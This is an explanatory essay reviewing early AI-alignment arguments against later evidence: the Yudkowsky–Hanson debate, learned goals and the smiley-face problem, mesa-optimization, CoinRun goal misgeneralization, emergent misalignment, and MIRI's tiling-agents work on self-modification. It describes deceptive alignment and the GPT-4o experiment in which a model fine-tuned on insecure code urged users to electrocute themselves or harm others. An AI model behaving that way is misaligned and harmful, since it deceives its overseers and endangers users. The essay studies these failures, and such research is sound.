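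A year later, on 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky wrote about the supposed contest between logic-based AI and neural networks. According to the summary in MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, these were "just two different designs out of many possible ones". He explained backpropagation, the method that calculates the slopes for gradient descent in a network with several layers, and said that it did well on a wide class of problems. He called such a network easier to analyse than a logic program whose symbols mean something only to the person typing them. He thought old-fashioned logical AI would not become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon.

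In the same post, Yudkowsky argues that people who thought AI was thirty years away had no reason to put off work on Friendliness, because even easy mathematics can take many years to discover. Researchers took seventeen years, from 1957 to 1974, to get from the first simple trainable network to backpropagation. In hindsight the idea looked so obvious to him that he would have guessed it took between five minutes and three days.

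In an essay on AI and global risk, also from 2008, he described neural networks as opaque and said that nobody could easily make them otherwise. He warned of a "nightmare scenario" in which researchers perfected powerful public techniques that could produce an AI but not a Friendly one. Anyone who wanted a Friendly AI would then have to redo three decades of work from scratch.

In the December 2008 post about alchemy, he listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

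- buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it;
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the Internet;
- program in a huge number of common-sense facts;
- scan a human brain and copy it part by part;
- evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved people.

Yudkowsky thought that the last two would eventually work, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say this about the first, which is the closest to what happened, but he did not call it impossible either. He objected that even if people could build an AI this way, they would have no reason to expect a good outcome. For all they knew, the AI "would go out and slaughter orphans".

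### The debate with Robin Hanson

That post was part of a long debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, a process they called "foom". The answer depended largely on whether a few deep insights separate ordinary software from general intelligence. If so, one small team, or one AI, might find them and pull ahead. If progress instead takes thousands of small improvements and a lot of hardware, it will probably be spread across a whole industry.

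Yudkowsky's evidence for the importance of insight came from biology. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people build things that no chimpanzee could. He inferred that human intelligence does not take a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power, and that most of the difference is in the design. He also thought evolution had designed the brain badly. He suspected that a mind about as formidable as a human one could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or even one from 1996, but called this a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it".

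Hanson distinguished a system's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small pieces it accumulates. He thought AI researchers had wasted effort on architecture while their systems were "starved for content". Even twenty insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it by only about a million (2²⁰), which he thought was far from enough for one project to take over the world. He added that some systems are just a mass of details, and that the record of great insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time.

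Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued about what an AI would need to be given. Yudkowsky pictured something like a baby, with good learning methods and raw data but less built-in knowledge than a human infant. Hanson replied that builders would have to find a way for it to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". This fits language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but Hanson had other approaches in mind. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts by hand since the 1980s, and he thought copies of human brains might well arrive before AI. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world, and he has turned out to be right.

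### What arrived

The deep learning revolution began in 2012 with AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto that won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Its main ingredients were decades old. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, AlexNet's most important feature was that its creators wrote it to run on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. According to the same review, the computing power used for machine learning doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, which works out to a 65,000-fold increase.

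In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Deep Blue's programmers had written its method for evaluating chess positions, but AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions through training. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned without human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Building it did not require new insight into Go or what people already knew about the game.

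GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, extended this to language. It had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion in total. It could translate or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers had held AI back by trying to build their own understanding of problems into their programs. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, this helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, such as search and learning, always overtook it. Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should build only the methods that find and capture this complexity. This was nearly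 the opposite of Yudkowsky's advice in 2008 that researchers should stop avoiding the problem of understanding intelligence.

### Three kinds of bad luck

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later described the organization's view around 2010 as he understood it. MIRI was not confident about how AI would arrive, but it expected people to gain at least some new insight into how intelligence works along the way. It did not think the most likely path was adding computing power to a slightly altered version of an old, failed approach.

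In Bensinger's view, humanity then got unlucky in three ways. AI techniques started working really well early, which left less time to work out alignment. They worked for reasons other than new insight into reasoning, so progress in AI did not bring progress in alignment. And the methods that worked are more opaque than most earlier AI.

The second piece of bad luck counts most against the forecast. If AI had come early through insight, people would have had less time, but each advance would also have taught them something useful for safety. They would have had longer to develop a theory separately if AI had come late through brute force. Whether AI came early is also hard to check against what people said at the time, because Yudkowsky refused to name even a decade in the debate with Hanson.

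Bensinger's account is partly second-hand. He began thinking about AGI risk in 2013 and had no strong view of his own about how AGI would arrive.

### Was the forecast wrong?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares Yudkowsky's and Hanson's forecasts with what had happened by 2023, and rates Hanson's as slightly better overall. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and AI is well ahead of brain emulation, as he expected. But he also expected algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and anyone who believed him would have been very surprised by the 2010s. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply "old methods more vigorously", which is a fair description of AlexNet. He was also right that designs would converge and that one project's improvements would help others. Most leading models now use the same basic architecture, the transformer.

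Some of the evidence is ambiguous. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as support for his side, since it played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that this was weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Yudkowsky has also said that GPT-3 fits his side, because a simple architecture generalised widely. He remembered telling Hanson that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it, but the review reports that a search of the debate's text did not find this argument.

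A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled a Facebook exchange from around 2017 in which Yudkowsky supposedly said that symbolic AI, not deep learning, would lead to AGI. In January 2026 the commenter found the old comments, struck out the recollection and wrote that it had important details wrong. The recollection is also hard to reconcile with the 2008 post, in which Yudkowsky dismissed the usual kind of symbolic AI.

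There is better evidence that Yudkowsky underestimated deep learning. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said he had not thought that stacking more transformer layers would lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He does not seem to have claimed that neural networks could never work, which would have been a broader mistake.

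The conditional warning of 2001 has held up much better. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match the human brain, though the true figure could be far higher or lower. One Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly that many, and companies have built clusters of 100,000 of them. On this estimate, such a cluster has the computing power of about 100,000 human brains, which is well past the last row of the table. Yudkowsky's picture for that row was wrong in one respect, since AI came from large, skilled and very well-funded teams rather than from an accident or a lone hacker. But those teams did not need a theory of how their systems reason, which was the danger he had described.

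The warning was good, but the plan treated the dangerous case as the exception. The guess about the 1996 desktop is harder to judge because it was about what a sufficiently clever designer could do, and nobody has shown that to be impossible just by failing to do it. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky attributed the need for huge computing power to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". That may be true, but it makes the claim nearly useless for forecasting, because those researchers are the ones who build AI.

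### Algorithms as well as computing power

This account so far may overstate the role of computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so developers can match the previous year's results with about a sixth of the computing power. By comparison, computing power grew fourfold a year from 2012 to 2020, doubling every six months.

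That comparison helps Yudkowsky's side of the argument with Hanson only somewhat. Even with better algorithms, AI still needs large amounts of computing power. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, even startups that use comparatively little of it buy machines that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008. The improvements also look closer to what Hanson expected than to the ten or so deep insights that Yudkowsky suggested in 2011 might be enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a large number of small improvements.

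What engineers learn from finding new algorithms matters more for safety. Typical improvements are a better mix of training data, a more stable way to adjust the weights, or an architecture that makes fuller use of the chips. Engineers often find them by training small models with and without a change and keeping whatever lowers the loss. Some of what they learn is precise. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data and computing power increase, so a company can estimate the loss of a large model before training it. But the loss measures how well the model predicts text, so the company can't use it to determine the model's goals or how it arrives at an answer.

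The best candidate for an insight into reasoning itself is the discovery that language models solve harder problems when they first write out intermediate steps, and that training can reward them for doing this well. Even here, engineers reward correct answers, and training determines which steps the model learns to take.

Most of this improves understanding of the training procedure, not of the network it produces. Yudkowsky had hoped for an understanding that would let programmers find the AI's goal and treat it as a guess they could correct. A team could know how to train a model with a sixth of the computing power needed last year and still have no idea where to look for its goal.

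## Goals learned from examples instead of written

In 2001, the year Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving machines good goals without writing the goals down. In his plan, quoted in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), people would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as "innate emotional values", so that human happiness would reward the more intelligent machines and human unhappiness would punish them. Hibbard thought such a machine could have unconditional love for all humans.

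The method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system receives rewards and learns to act in ways that bring more of them. The machine learns from examples what to count as happiness, so nobody has to define it. Companies now train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, so the argument that followed applies to these models too.

### Smiles and smiley faces

In a 2006 draft of a chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained this way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence with that goal might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because they are much easier to mass-produce than happy people.

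In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that the story contradicts itself by assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and that face recognition systems were already identifying people in surveillance video.

Yudkowsky answered that being able to tell two things apart is not the same as classifying them the way someone wants. A computer can tell any two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but nothing in the pixels marks one as a good example. He illustrated this with two invented datasets. The AI learns from the first, which is labeled, while it is still simple, and encounters the second, which is unlabeled, after it has become superintelligent.

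| Items | First dataset | Second dataset, if "plus" means a smiling person | Second dataset, if "plus" means anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| human smiles | 3, labelled plus | 2 plus | 2 plus |
| dogs, cats, boats and a car | 12, labelled minus | 8 minus (no car) | 8 minus (no car) |
| galaxies and nanofactories | none | 5 minus | 5 minus |
| tiny smiley faces | none | 3 minus | 3 plus |

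Both rules fit all fifteen labels, so the labels alone don't determine which one the learner adopts. That depends on its *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern it favours when several fit. A cleverer AI would see the difference between a smile and a smiley face more clearly, but it would not learn from that which rule the programmers had in mind.

In the loan example, with eight kinds of applicant, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible policies for approving or refusing each kind. If the bank's records cover only six kinds, four policies fit them perfectly. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* does the same count for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into two classes is 2 raised to that number. Each labelled image halves the number of sortings that remain, but even a billion labels would leave an astronomical number,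 so a learner's success on new images must come almost entirely from its bias.

The count proves that examples alone don't determine the goal, but it doesn't show that a network will learn the wrong one. Networks classify most new photographs correctly, so their biases must overlap considerably with ours.

Hibbard relied on something like this match in his reply to Yudkowsky three days later. He argued that people constantly depend on agreeing about how to categorize things. An AI rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn that consensus, including that a tiny smiley face is not a human. Hibbard had also dropped the hard-wiring. In his 2004 version, human agreement reinforces the AI's definition of happiness, happiness under that definition reinforces all its other behavior, and the AI keeps learning. He did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever,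 so about the most anyone could claim was that it was "more likely" to.

Yudkowsky thought this moved the problem without solving it, because the AI would now have to learn from examples what counts as agreement. It might learn a definition that tiny molecular speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" would satisfy.

He added two objections in *Magical Categories*. The first is about cases that nobody considered when labelling the examples. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help an AI decide whether it was murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman, because no ancient Greek was ever on life support. People have to settle such a case with values that played no part in labelling the pictures.

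Even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would make a bad goal. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it was strong, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles. It would still be classifying smiles correctly, so the mistake would be in the choice of smiles as its goal.

### The tank story

Yudkowsky supported his argument with a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs correctly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on further photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

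Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, and it probably isn't. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, collected many versions for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they contradict one another. In some the army is sorting American tanks from Russian ones, and in others the network has learned to detect the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. Branwen traces the story to a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

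A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, does have a source. But the researchers trained that network badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Branwen thinks the problem is real but the tank story exaggerates it. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective is a better example of the problem.

### An objective inside the network

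Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about whether examples could give an AI the right reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) asks whether the trained system would pursue that reward, even if it were exactly what the programmers wanted.

Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky with their toaster, they began by separating what a system is for from what it pursues, if it pursues anything. By an *optimizer* they meant a system that searches through possible actions, plans or other options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Deep Blue, which searched for winning positions, fits this definition, and so does gradient descent, which searches through possible weights. If gradient descent finds a network that itself runs a search, there are two optimizers. The second has an *inner objective* that no programmer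 wrote. (They called it a "mesa-objective", from a Greek word for "below".)

Training favours inner objectives that produce good results on the training examples, and several may do so equally well. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first goes to the doors and the second to the red objects. The labels in Yudkowsky's smile example also fit more than one goal, but in the maze the programmers rewarded exactly the right thing.

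This creates two problems, while the early writers had mostly discussed one. *Outer alignment* means making the reward or loss match what people want, and *inner alignment* means making the network's own objective match the reward or loss. In the most worrying failure, *deceptive alignment*, a network with a different objective understands what its trainers reward and pursues it only to serve that objective.

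Hubinger and colleagues thought that image classifiers generally do not have an inner objective. They described the conditions under which training produces an inner objective as "very poorly understood".

### Agents that ran past the coin

Researchers soon produced the failure from the maze thought experiment in practice. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

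*CoinRun* (2023) reports results for a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. A program that made only random rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. But the experimenters knew what to vary because they had created the coincidence themselves, whereas a programmer would have to think of smiley faces before labeling them "minus".

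Langosco and colleagues ran other versions:

- **Colour or shape:** They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.
- **Keys and chests:** An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though spare keys earned nothing.

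The second result shows how something useful as a means can become a goal in its own right. But the experiments tested only behaviour. An agent that runs right may have an inner objective of reaching the wall, or it may have no objective and just a strong habit of running right. The agents were also small networks playing simple games, very different from language models.

### Evolution as a precedent

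On a much larger scale, natural selection favoured genes that spread and produced people, who have goals of their own and use birth control. Hubinger and colleagues used this comparison to explain their terms, but added in a footnote that they did not expect it to survive "intense scrutiny". They saw it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that a selection process can produce agents with their own goals.

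Yudkowsky made it carry much more weight in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He called evolution the only known case in which an outer process of optimization produced a general intelligence, and drew three lessons from it:

- **The goal did not carry over.** Evolution selected on a simple and exact criterion for a very long time, but people do not explicitly want to maximise their genetic fitness.
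- **The break came late.** Farming did not separate people from evolution's criterion. Contraception and much else then arrived in one fast burst, so a system may look aligned until shortly before it becomes dangerous.
- **Abilities spread further than goals.** A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training corrects. A wrong goal that happens to score well in training gets no such correction.

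*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, brought the argument to general readers. According to the online resources for its second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", AIs are code running on computers, but they differ from handcrafted software and violate assumptions people normally make about human inventions. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", compares AI training with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but left them happy to use condoms.

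The best-known objection came from the AI researcher Quintin Pope in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities without a matching improvement in its alignment. Pope argued that humans made such a jump for a reason that does not apply to AI.

An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning disappears when it dies, because only genes pass to the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while the genes update once. The leap in human abilities came from removing this one bottleneck, when culture began to pass on part of what people had learned. Pope calculated that even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

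AI companies have no comparable waste to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. Pope wrote that a developer could repeat what evolution did only by building an inner learner whose loss function doesn't mention human values, giving it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He compared this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. He thought AI might still improve very quickly, for instance by doing AI research, but he expected AI systems to stay aligned fairly well through such jumps.

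*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls Pope's conclusion "quite a leap", because explaining one development in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence about everything else. By that standard, people would have to give up most arguments from precedent. The objection is fair as far as it goes, but Pope's explanation does remove most of the support for Yudkowsky's second lesson, since the late burst depended on culture. It weakens the first lesson less, because the CoinRun agents also failed to acquire the goal they were trained on, and culture played no part in that failure.

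Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but they think the differences make things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to the book, they point out that natural selection has to work through a genome of about 750 megabytes. The most compact way to make people who seem like good friends may have been to make people who really are. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly, so it has room for a vast number of conversational patterns and less need to produce real friendliness. A model can also learn to predict friendly people without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

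This answer also weakens the argument from evolution. If evolution and training differ so much that training would not produce friendship, it is hard to see why the history of contraception should be much evidence about training. This leaves the general claim that rewarding behaviour does not determine the goal behind it, which the smile datasets already illustrate without any biology.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests that breeding is closer than natural selection to what AI companies do, because a breeder has a purpose, examines each generation and can change course. Breeding has a mixed record. Breeders have produced dogs that are reliably fond of people, but by selecting pugs for flat faces, they also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

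### Insecure code and broader harm

The clearest evidence from language models came by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaved well, to write code with security holes. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset.) When they asked the model about other things, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity. None of this was in the new data, and models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

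Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the effect depended on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards as interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They compared two versions of each model, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code, by having them complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the large models, wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

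GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the twelve open models did in both of their training runs. Those two had 235 billion and 671 billion weights, and larger models were generally more susceptible. The low overall count is less reassuring because the most capable models tend to be large.

More encouragingly, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before misalignment appeared. In five of seven cases, stopping training early kept at least 90% of the skill with no statistically significant misalignment. Those models could still have been slightly misaligned, and someone has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

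Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the change in GPT-4o was more limited than a turn to evil, and partly predictable. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. They reported the best-performing layer of each network, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

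Misalignment depended on the format of the training data as well as its content. It fell by an average of 52.5% when Li and colleagues rewrote the data in another format, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code. When they instead told a model in its prompt to act evil, the harmfulness of its answers did not depend on the distance. Li and colleagues took this difference as evidence against the popular idea that fine-tuning brings out an "evil persona".

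The cause is still unsettled. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list three competing explanations: a harmful persona already latent in the model, the intent that the training data implies, and something about the training process itself. Researchers have supported each with different models and data, so nobody can yet compare them fairly. To make comparison easier, Domingues and colleagues used one procedure to test eight open models on thirteen datasets, excluding test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways, for example in how often they deceived users or gave dangerous advice.

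Whatever the cause, this is the smile problem again. Betley and colleagues' examples of insecure code fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the user". Nothing in the data showed which was meant, and GPT-4o's answers fell somewhere between the two. More hopefully, good behaviour might also spread beyond the examples. But if Li and colleagues are right, it too would spread most reliably to situations that resemble the training data.

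### What language models know about values

Hibbard's faith in consensus looks better now than it did in 2006, because language models learn a good deal from their training text about what people value. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has made the related point that networks learned to produce convincing human faces from examples, even though nobody can write down exactly what a face is.

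Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI should therefore think alignment easier than it once did. His claim is easy to misread, because it involves three different achievements:

1. An AI understands what people value. Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought this would be the obstacle.
2. People have a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. An AI that understood human values but lied or kept silent would not provide one.
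3. An AI cares about the outcomes that this function rates highly.

Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to the second. It gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what people mean, not just what they literally say. He does not claim it has achieved the third, but he says MIRI used to describe both as hard. In a well-known essay by Yudkowsky, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish can go horribly wrong because he left out almost everything he cared about. In a 2017 talk, Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because Mickey had told it to fill a cauldron, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

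In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected, at any point since 1996, that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting a goal into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might include them, but getting them was never the main obstacle to building it.

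Another commenter argued that asking GPT-4 what is good solves no more of the problem than phoning a random person and asking them. Someone else replied that the person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. That is an advantage, but the AI would still have to act on the advice.

The texts from 2004 to 2008 support some of what each side says. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky planned to have an already intelligent AI work out what people would want, so he can't have thought that understanding people was beyond it. In the 2006 email, he agreed that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from smiles. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda still distinguished working out the intended goals from pursuing them, and stated that a system has to be built to do both.

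*Magical Categories* is harder to reconcile with MIRI's answer. Yudkowsky wrote there that the real problem was "one of communication", conveying the boundaries of a category like "good", whereas novices imagine the problem is forcing an AI to obey when it would rather do something else. He said that no training data could fully convey those boundaries during the AI's childhood, when it would be less intelligent than people. GPT-4 was well short of superintelligence, and it had learned a great deal about them from training data.

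Barnett is right that Yudkowsky once treated conveying the concept to an AI as a central difficulty, and that language models have made it easier. MIRI is right that the old texts contain no claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand us. Yudkowsky's strongest claim in 2008 was about cases nobody had yet imagined, and GPT-4's good answers to familiar questions are little evidence of how it would handle those. Modern writing covers life support, so a model trained on it is better prepared for that case than an AI that had seen only ancient Greeks.

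Barnett grants in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, or might even be lying about its motives. He finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of these models do. He adds that this doesn't show that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align.

Emergent misalignment is a reason not to take much comfort from a model's knowledge. After training on a few thousand samples of bad code, GPT-4o began recommending electrocution, though it presumably still knew that electrocution is dangerous. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o was only pretending to care beforehand, since training can change the real goals of a person or a machine. In ordinary conversation, a model that cares about people and a model that merely predicts what a caring one would say may give the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers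 would have to find situations where they behave differently, or read the goal from the network itself.

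## Proofs about agents that rewrite themselves

An AI whose code states exactly the right goal can still lose that goal by rewriting the code badly. Yudkowsky thought in 2004 that preventing this was fairly straightforward in theory, but it turned out to be hard even in very simple models. MIRI researchers studied an AI that changes its own code only when it can prove that the new version will keep the goal.

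If an AI rewrote itself often, strong evidence that each rewrite preserved its goal would not be enough. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the goal, the chance that the goal survived would be about 37% after a million rewrites and less than one in 20,000 after ten million. A valid proof adds no such risk at each step, though its assumptions may be wrong or the hardware may fail.

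### A parent and its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models an AI that rewrites itself as a parent that builds a successor and hands over control. The paper calls agents "tiling" if they approve successors very like themselves, with similar goals. The name comes from the way the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor.

The parent reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference. T might consist of the standard axioms for whole numbers plus a description of the agent's surroundings. The goal is also a formal statement. Safe(b) means "if the agent takes action b, it keeps the goal". The parent takes action b only after proving Safe(b) in T. The successor follows the same rule but may be much better at finding proofs.

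The parent can't check the successor by working out everything it will do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The parent has to trust the successor for general reasons, much as Deep Blue's programmers trusted it to look for winning positions even though they didn't know its next move.

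### The Löbian obstacle

The natural argument for trusting the successor has three steps:

1. The successor will take an action b only if it has a proof of Safe(b) in T.
2. If T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, it will keep the goal.

The parent can confirm step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 looks harmless, since the parent already relies on T for all its own decisions. But the parent acts only on proofs in T, so it needs T itself to prove step 2, and for every action the successor might take. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. For any consistent theory T that includes basic arithmetic, and any statement S:

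If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

In other words, T can prove that its own proofs of S are correct only when it can prove S anyway. Let b be the action "delete the goal". If T proved step 2 for every action, it would prove it for b, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove Safe(b). The parent would be permitted to delete its goal, or to do anything else. A trustworthy T can't prove that every action is safe, so it can't prove step 2 for every action. The parent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can't even approve leaving itself unchanged, because its future self also counts as a successor.

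If S is "0 = 1", then "if T proves S, then S" amounts to "T is consistent". Löb's theorem then implies that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S". Gödel had shown how to write such self-referential sentences. The proof starts from the assumption that T proves "if T proves S, then S".

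1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that it proves L. Combining this with L gives S, so T proves S.
2. By the assumption, S follows. All of this reasoning works inside T, so T proves "if T proves L, then S".
3. That sentence is L, so T proves L.
4. T can confirm that it proves L, and with step 2 this gives S.

### A ladder with ten rungs

The simplest solution is for each generation to trust only theories weaker than its own. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on up to T₁₀. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because no theory includes the assumption that whatever it proves is true.

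An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈, and so on. The tenth rewrite produces an agent that reasons in T₀. T₀ assumes nothing about the truth of its own proofs or any other theory's, so the agent can't use this argument to approve an eleventh rewrite.

Starting at a higher level only delays reaching the bottom. An agent that starts at level one million and rewrites itself once a second gets there in about eleven and a half days. Each generation also accepts fewer mathematical assumptions than its parent, which is odd for an AI that is supposed to be improving itself.

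A reviewer of MIRI's work suggested that a ladder of some finite height might be good enough. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that the trouble with self-trust was a symptom, and that MIRI wanted to know why the best existing models of abstract reasoning could not handle reasoning about themselves. He added that MIRI was not refusing to pick a large height for an agent it planned to run.

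### Better partial solutions

One partial solution from the tiling work, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol, κ (kappa), for an unspecified whole number, and the goal becomes "nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps". The theory also gets a weaker version of step 2. If the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

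Suppose κ happens to be 10. The successor acts on a proof that nothing will go wrong for ten steps. The parent, applying the weaker rule, can conclude only that nothing will go wrong for the successor's first nine steps. But the parent has already checked its own step, so the total is ten again. The successor can repeat the argument with the same theory, so no generation is weaker than the one before. However, the agent's guarantee always covers only the next κ steps, not all future steps.

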